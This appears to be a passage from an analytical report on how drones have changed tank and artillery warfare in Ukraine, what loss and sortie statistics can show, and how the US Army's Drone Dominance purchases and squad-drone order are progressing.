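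Russia began using tanks again that October. It had saved up vehicles while its infantry attacked on foot and on bikes, and had added armor to many of the vehicles. One turtle tank heading for Siversk, in eastern Ukraine, withstood around 25 mines and FPV drones before another drone disabled it. Trench Art's *Ukraine's Killer Drones Just Hit A Wall* appears to describe the same assault. The tank led with a mine roller, followed by three infantry fighting vehicles, three all-terrain vehicles and about 20 motorcycles. The Ukrainian defenders claimed to have destroyed all of them. Repeated attacks of this kind did land infantry at Mala Tokmachka, farther south.

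Axe had by then concluded that turtle tanks work. Trench Art's *70 Drone Strikes to Kill 1 'Difficult' Porcupine Tank* describes an even tougher example that survived more than 70 drone strikes. Seventy drones cost only $35,000, a little over 1% of the tank's $3 million price, but few units could launch that many during one assault. However, RBC-Ukraine's *Russian 'tank-turtle' destroyed by drones* (2026) reports that Russia has a limited number of such tanks and usually puts them at the head of a column.

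Terajima (2026), in *No tanks, lone soldiers*, reports that by September 2026 tanks were again a rare sight and Russia was sending soldiers forward alone. But a month later Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire, and both got home escorted by Ukrainian drones (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire*). A Ukrainian analyst cited by Mukhina (2026), in *Drones have not killed tank*, draws a similar lesson from Operation Vivaldi, another Ukrainian action. The safe return of the tank and Bradley is only weak evidence of how likely the next such trip is to succeed.

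Watling offers better evidence that armor can still attack. The Ukrainian units he studied prepare for several days before sending in tanks. They map the defenders' guns and drone crews, destroy what they can, and cut the supply routes with mines and FPV drones. They then jam the remaining enemy drones while the tanks and infantry close in. He reports that a suitably modified armored vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. Only two commanders, both of whom helped develop the tactics, provided estimates of losses. They put losses in successful attacks of this kind at 5% in good terrain and 10% in bad terrain, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults that don't use these methods. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones exaggerates the benefit, since failed attacks tend to have higher losses whatever the method.

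### What the loss counts can show

By June 1, 2025, the open-source project Oryx had counted 4,030 lost Russian tanks and 8,833 other armored fighting vehicles, according to Powers. Russia began the full-scale invasion with between 2,800 and 3,330 operational tanks. It was able to lose more tanks than it started with because it refurbished thousands from Soviet-era storage.

Ukraine's claims are much higher. Army Technology's *Ukraine claims 10,000th Russian tank kill of the war* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced its 10,000th destroyed Russian tank in February 2025. Oryx works from photographs and video, so it misses losses that nobody recorded. Powers points out that the Ukrainian total can count the same tank twice if it is damaged, repaired and hit again. The true number probably lies between the two counts.

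Working out what destroyed the vehicles is harder. Trench Art's *Russia Is So Scared Of Ukrainian Drones* attributes to drones 65% of the more than 22,000 armored vehicles and other heavy equipment that Russia lost in 43 months. But FPV drones film their own attacks, so their kills are more likely to leave evidence than kills by mines. The analyst Andrew Perpetua logged 641 videos of Russian losses from April 9, 2024, and 456 of them, or 71%, were of drone attacks. His tally for that day included only 43 destroyed or abandoned vehicles, so drones' share of the videos can't be taken as their share of the vehicles.

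Many vehicles are also lost for more than one reason. If a mine breaks a tank's track and a drone then burns the tank, the loss may be attributed to the drone, even though the tank might have escaped if it hadn't hit the mine. Poor tactics can matter just as much, because a tank that attacks alone in daylight gives drone crews more chances than one that moves behind smoke and jamming.

A fall in losses also doesn't show that tanks have become safer. If Russia sends a twentieth as many tanks into battle as before and loses a tenth as many, each tank is twice as likely to be lost. Measuring the risk requires knowing how many tanks went into battle, which neither army publishes.

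### Drones and guns

Trench Art compares a two-pound FPV drone carrying one pound of explosive with a 100-pound artillery shell carrying 25 pounds. Some drones carry more, up to 1.5 kilograms (3.3 pounds) according to Jajcay, but the shell still has several times the explosive and hits much harder. It can collapse a dugout that a small drone would barely damage. The shell also flies about 15 miles (24 kilometers), while Jajcay's pilots often attacked front-line targets from up to 10 kilometers away.

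The drone's advantage is accuracy. A pilot can follow a moving vehicle or aim for an open hatch, whereas an ordinary shell lands somewhere near the point the crew chose. Watling says it takes eight to ten shells to be confident of destroying a soft target, such as an unarmored vehicle. Ten shells contain 250 pounds of explosive, and one well-placed drone might do the same with a pound or two. Laser-guided shells can match that accuracy and jamming doesn't affect them, but something, often another drone, has to keep a laser on the target.

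Artillery has an advantage over FPV drones in bad weather. Wind, rain, snow and fog can all ground an FPV drone. Few have night vision, which doubles the price, and winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours. Artillery can keep firing at positions its crews have already located. Both armies try to attack in bad weather because the other side's drones can't see them. An army that relied only on FPV drones would be weakest at night and in bad weather.

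Reconnaissance drones make guns more effective by correcting their fire, but drones also make guns easier to find. Euromaidan Press, summarizing a report by Hambling, describes Ukrainian teams that use radar such as the American AN/TPQ-36, which traces shells back to the gun. Other crews watch for muzzle flashes and strike before the gun can move. Gunners have responded by digging single guns into tree lines behind mesh screens. They check the sky before firing, seldom fire more than ten rounds at a time, and keep ammunition some distance away.

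These precautions work fairly well. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drone strikes destroy only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because the Russians recover and repair many damaged ones. That strengthens Mittal's case for attacking ammunition trucks, which rarely survive a hit.

Drones have also made range a problem for artillery. Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants newer 155 mm shells because older ones such as the M107 can't reach the enemy from outside the area that drones threaten. The request also shows that Ukraine expects to keep needing artillery. It turned to FPV drones partly because it was short of shells in early 2024, when Congress was blocking American aid. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* concludes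 that drones have complemented artillery and tanks without replacing them.

### How often FPV drones work

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its missions. The drone reached the right target and exploded in 43% of sorties. If missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming are included, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30%. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off.

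Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, friendly jamming in about 3%, and interference from other drones in at least another 3%. In about 10%, the drone hit the target but its charge failed to explode. If these categories don't overlap, only about one sortie in ten failed for any other reason, including pilot error.

The radio link was therefore the main weakness. If the 37% of sorties lost to jamming and interference had succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have been 68%. Fiber-optic drones avoid those losses, but Jajcay estimates that they cost about twice as much. Each hit would then cost somewhat more than with radio-controlled drones, even if no cable ever snagged.

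His stronger objection is that most of the team's targets had already been hit by a mortar or by a bomb from a reusable drone. Only a single-digit percentage of missions achieved a precision strike that no other weapon could have made. He remembers no target beyond mortar range. Watling's data are consistent with this, since most FPV kills happened within 3 kilometers of Ukraine's forward positions.

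At $500 a sortie and a 43% success rate, each hit cost about $1,160. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so the same money buys at least 11 shells, and a good crew can start landing them within five minutes. The mortar is probably the better buy against soldiers in a trench, but most shells would miss a moving tank, and a near miss does little to thick armor. Jajcay's figures come from one team in one heavily jammed sector, but he has no obvious reason to make his own unit look bad.

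The usual reply is that drones now do most of the killing. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports Ukraine's January 2026 announcement that drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets it destroyed. Ukraine had recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results* lists nearly 240,000 hits on personnel, 62,000 on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy vehicles.

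These figures are consistent with Jajcay's. He measured how often a sortie succeeds, while the 80% is the drones' share of everything destroyed. An army can reach a high share with unreliable weapons if it launches enough of them. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's FPV output in 2025 at 4.5 million, which would mean fewer than one recorded hit for every five drones built, even including hits by larger bomber drones. This is only a rough check, because some of the drones were presumably still in storage at the end of the year.

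The 29,000 hits on heavy vehicles in one year also overstate the number destroyed. The hits number more than double the 12,863 tanks and other armored vehicles that Oryx documented in the first 39 months of the full-scale war, so many must have been repeat hits on the same vehicles or hits on vehicles that survived. Ukraine awards units points for confirmed hits, which gives crews a reason to strike a wreck again if repeat hits earn points.

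The 80% figure is evidence against one part of Jajcay's case. Mortars and guns could have done most of this work more cheaply only if Ukraine had enough of them, with enough shells, in the right places. Senior officers in its drone regiments told Watling that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they lack alternatives. Jajcay advises NATO armies to put mortars and better loitering munitions first, which could be sound advice for a force that can afford both but useless to a Ukrainian brigade that is short of shells.

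## What the US Army should learn, and what it has done

Jajcay's advice to NATO armies is about which weapons to buy. Mittal's work has more to say about how to buy them.

He and his two West Point colleagues did recommend some equipment directly in their paper on cyber-attacks, including jamming detectors. A detector might have saved soldiers in the simulated ambush without any improvement to the drone. The simulation also seems to offer a lesson about training, though this is only an inference. Squad leaders who practice with perfect video will probably trust a bad picture in combat.

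Mittal's 2024 column compares Russia with Ukraine, so any advice to the US Army has to be inferred from its argument. Mittal blamed Russia's decline partly on an acquisition process too slow to adopt commercial technology, and American generals describe their own process similarly. In June 2025 General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, dismissed the Pentagon's five-year planning cycles and its "programs of record" (purchases with approved requirements and long-term funding) as "just old thinking", according to DefenseScoop (2025). He complained that these programs take years and that the equipment can be largely obsolete by the time soldiers get it. KSE Institute (2025), a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, likewise found that American procurement suits complex systems with long development cycles.

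If Mittal is right about Russia, the Army should buy more commercial technology, from more companies, and replace it sooner. That doesn't mean the Army needs the same drones as Ukraine, or as many.

### How Ukraine buys drones

According to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, Ukraine's government reserved part of the defense budget for new equipment from commercial firms and wrote new rules that let companies outside the traditional arms industry sell to the military quickly. It also simplified electronic purchasing and allowed individual military units to buy for themselves.

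Most Ukrainian drone developers send technicians to the front after the sale to collect information and make upgrades, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, so designs keep changing. The founder of one Ukrainian startup told the center that even in Ukraine a company has to be "close to the front to keep up with changes". The number of Ukrainian drone manufacturers rose from seven in 2022 to at least 500 in 2026.

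If Russian jammers start covering the frequencies that one brigade's drones use, the crews notice within a day because their drones stop arriving. A visiting technician fits a different radio, the brigade orders the new version with its own money, and neighboring brigades copy the order if it works. Manufacturers presumably listen because the brigade can buy from a competitor if they can't fix the problem. Western firms have had less reason to listen. A Ukrainian regimental commander quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Ukraine is a Crucible of Innovation, Not a Perfect Blueprint* complained that Western drones fail as soon as they encounter Russian jamming, and that most of the companies ignore reports of the drones' flaws.

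An army at peace can copy Ukraine's purchasing rules. In March 2026 the US Army opened an online store where its units, other government buyers and allied countries can order drones it has already vetted (U.S. Army, *US Army launches online marketplace to revolutionize drone acquisition*, 2026). The store resembles the Ukrainian system, except that American units choose from a list someone else has approved.

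The feedback is much harder to copy, since no American unit faces Russian jammers every day. Engineers can reproduce last month's jamming on a test range, but they have to guess how it will change. Wartime demand also keeps hundreds of manufacturers in business. Ukrainian crews use up their drones quickly, while a peacetime army has to store most of what it buys, and stored drones become obsolete about as fast as those in use.

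Ukrainian units also tolerate faults that a peacetime buyer might not. Jajcay's team kept flying even though many of its drones couldn't take off. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article on how militaries adopt artificial intelligence, Ruzic (2026) treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system for similar reasons, although he agrees that America's problem is its institutions, not its technology. A Modern War Institute author who spent seven months in Ukraine with units, officials and manufacturers is keener to copy the country, and argues that the United States must not overlook how these groups work.

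### The squad order and the million drones

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to equip "every squad" with cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, starting with combat units in the Indo-Pacific. He also wanted drones in all relevant combat training, including mock battles between drone forces, DefenseScoop reported. The deadline is somewhat uncertain, because an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics summary of a Breaking Defense article gives it as the end of fiscal 2026, September 30, 2026.

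Later in 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll announced a plan to buy a million drones within two to three years, as Task & Purpose's *The Army is going to buy a million drones* reports. The Army was then buying only about 50,000 a year, according to UNITED24 Media. It would have to buy drones at almost seven times that rate to reach a million in three years, or ten times to do so in two. Driscoll called it "a big lift" but thought the Army could do it.

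The Army also began to change its units and tactics. Military.com (2025) describes new reconnaissance companies that combine drones, electronic warfare and traditional scouts, and a review of how tanks should fight. By March 2026 the Army was describing its doctrine changes as force-wide, and a Washington National Guard brigade was preparing its long-range surveillance soldiers to join one of the new companies (U.S. Army, *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*, 2026). *Transforming in Contact* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, proposes a separate Army command for unmanned systems, modeled on Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces.

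Units that tried the new drones had trouble managing the airspace, and buying more drones makes this harder. The U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future* reports that almost every panel that discussed drones at an Army conference raised the problem. Small drones have to share the sky with crewed aircraft, larger drones and enemy drones. A soldier who sees a quadcopter overhead may have seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. Ukraine hasn't fully solved this either, since its units still bring down one another's drones by jamming.

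### The Gauntlets

The Pentagon's main purchasing effort is the Drone Dominance Program, which grew out of Hegseth's July 2025 order. Companies bring drones to a competition called a Gauntlet, where military operators fly them, and the Pentagon orders from the manufacturers with the best scores. This reproduces part of the Ukrainian model, because the people who fly the drones help decide which ones the military buys.

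The original plan called for four Gauntlets over two years, with a budget of about $1 billion. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* sets out the intended prices. In the first round, 12 companies would make 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, for a total of $150 million. By the last round, five companies would make 150,000 drones at $2,300 each. A Ukrainian FPV drone costs about $500, so the first price is about ten times as high and the last is more than four times as high. Disabling a tank takes eight drones on average, which would cost $40,000 even at $5,000 each, a small fraction of the tank's price. The higher price matters more when the target is a motorcycle or two soldiers in a trench.

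Part of the extra cost comes from American law, which bars the military from using the cheap Chinese parts that both Ukraine and Russia depend on. Roblin (2026) thinks American companies can assemble FPV drones at close to Ukrainian prices but can't get enough permitted motors, batteries, chips and sensors (*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

The delivery record supports him. Eleven companies won orders after the first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026. They were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By August 25, more than five months after the contest, the Pentagon had received 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60%, and only three companies had finished. Neros Technologies, the first to finish, got a bonus order for 2,000 more. Some of the delivered drones, including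 all 2,000 from Ukrainian Defense Drones, were still waiting for inspection. Roblin doesn't know whether inspectors had found forbidden parts or were just slow.

Program officials knew about the shortage and meant the orders to encourage companies to make more parts. That is a reasonable way to start an industry, but it conflicted with a deadline only months away. In July, the Pentagon official in charge of building up the industry said the effort was still in its earliest and hardest phase, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). The government was tightening the rules on American-made parts at the same time.

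The second Gauntlet ended in September at Fort Carson, Colorado. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Perennial Autonomy won the long-distance contest, and Neros won the close-combat contest. All 11 models in the long-distance tests reached 15 kilometers, but only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometers.

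The drones have probably improved, but by less than the comparison suggests, because the second figure covers only models that the organizers tested at long distance. Flying 15 kilometers over Colorado is also easier than flying that far through Russian jamming.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Officials called them cheaper than the first batch, but Harper gives no price, so it isn't clear whether costs are falling as fast as planned. Harper counts roughly 30,000 drones from the first round, which would bring total orders to about 90,000. The program now aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. Greenberg (2026), in *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow*, puts the original target at 340,000, though the two targets may cover different periods.

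Greenberg also reports that the Pentagon announced in early October that it would delay a contest it had added for bomber drones, which carry heavier loads than FPV drones, from October to November. It planned to spend $30 million on up to 1,200 of them, or at least $25,000 each. The contest was delayed because about half of the 17 invited companies were Ukrainian, and they struggled with Ukraine's export controls, long shipping times and American visas. One of the Ukrainian companies, Stellarion, had nearly missed a trial in Michigan in June because its drones arrived on the morning it was due to set up, while many American competitors had had weeks to prepare theirs.

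A one-month delay does little harm by itself. But buying from Ukrainian companies is the closest the Pentagon can get to wartime feedback without being at war, and these companies can bring lessons from last month's fighting only if their engineers and drones can cross the border in time.

### Has every squad got its drones?

The Pentagon's tracker counts drones rather than squads, so it gives only a rough answer. For comparison, the commander of one brigade of the 101st Airborne Division told a U.S. Army press event that he took over 500 drones to a training exercise in April 2026, including more than 225 one-way drones. If the brigade has three infantry battalions, each with three rifle companies of three platoons, and each platoon has three rifle squads, then it has 81 rifle squads and took almost three one-way drones for each.

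At that rate, the 13,440 drones delivered by August 25 would supply about 60 brigades, roughly as many as the Army has, including the National Guard. In theory, that was enough to give every rifle squad a few. But some drones hadn't passed inspection, the Marines are due a share, and "every squad" presumably includes engineers and military police as well as infantry. The tracker also leaves out drones that some units received through other programs.

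A squad with three one-way drones will soon use them up if it trains with them. Ukraine plans to make seven million drones in 2026, or about 19,000 a day, so the entire American delivery is less than a day of planned Ukrainian output. If "equipped" means that a squad has enough drones for both training and combat, the Army almost certainly won't meet the deadline.

### Would the lessons apply to a war with China?

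Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British defense institute RUSI, argues in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that the Americans are learning from the wrong war, because the lessons of Ukraine don't apply to a conflict with China. He acknowledges that drones matter in Ukraine, writing that small drones account for up to 70% of casualties in some parts of the front.

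His earlier writing suggests one reason that figure may mislead other armies. *The UAV Illusion* (2025), a blog post about that work, compares Ukraine's drones with the Allied bombing of Germany. The post argues that bombing was the Western Allies' only direct way to attack until 1944, so their heavy use of it doesn't show that it was the best weapon. Ukraine also turned to drones out of necessity, a view that Watling's interviews with its drone officers support.

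Distance is a further reason to doubt that small drones would matter as much against China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, nearly nine times the 15 kilometers that drones had to fly in the second Gauntlet. Such drones couldn't reach a fleet in the middle of the strait. They could help troops on the beach stop a landing, but only if they were already on the island, since ships bringing more would have to get past Chinese missiles. Hegseth nevertheless gave Indo-Pacific units priority for drones. Distance is less of a problem for long-range strike drones, which can easily cross the strait, but most of the drones in the American program so far are small.

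Supporters of mass purchases also cite China. Driscoll's plan is partly a response to how fast China produces drones, according to UNITED24 Media, and American troops might face those drones whatever they carry themselves. The Army might also have to fight Russia, whose drones have entered Poland and Romania. KSE Institute cites those incursions as proof that drones already threaten NATO territory.

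Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* takes a position between the two. It accepts that the lessons would apply to a fortified, mostly static front where both sides have had decades to dig in, a description that fits Korea. But it argues that a counterattack in the Baltic region, under heavy jamming from both sides, would depend on maneuver and need a different kind of force. Judging each theater separately seems more useful than giving one answer for the whole Army. A brigade bound for Korea could reasonably train with hundreds of FPV drones, while one bound for the Pacific islands might need air defenses and long-range missiles more.

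Training time and attention are probably more at stake than money, at least so far. The Drone Dominance Program's $1.1 billion would buy at most about 220 Patriot missiles at more than $5 million each. Time and attention are harder to replace, and an army that practices mainly for trench warfare could be badly prepared for a war at sea and in the air.

Mittal's 2024 argument can support either side. He thought that a few well-equipped units could be enough in a short war of movement, but not in a war of attrition. If so, the case for a million drones depends on how long a war with China would last. His view that wars are won partly in factories is a reason to build up American suppliers of motors and batteries now, whichever drones use them. Both points are inferences from a column about Russia and Ukraine, not positions that Mittal took on China. Bronk's supporters could answer that a factory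 for quadcopter motors would do little to help make the missiles that a Pacific war would use up first.
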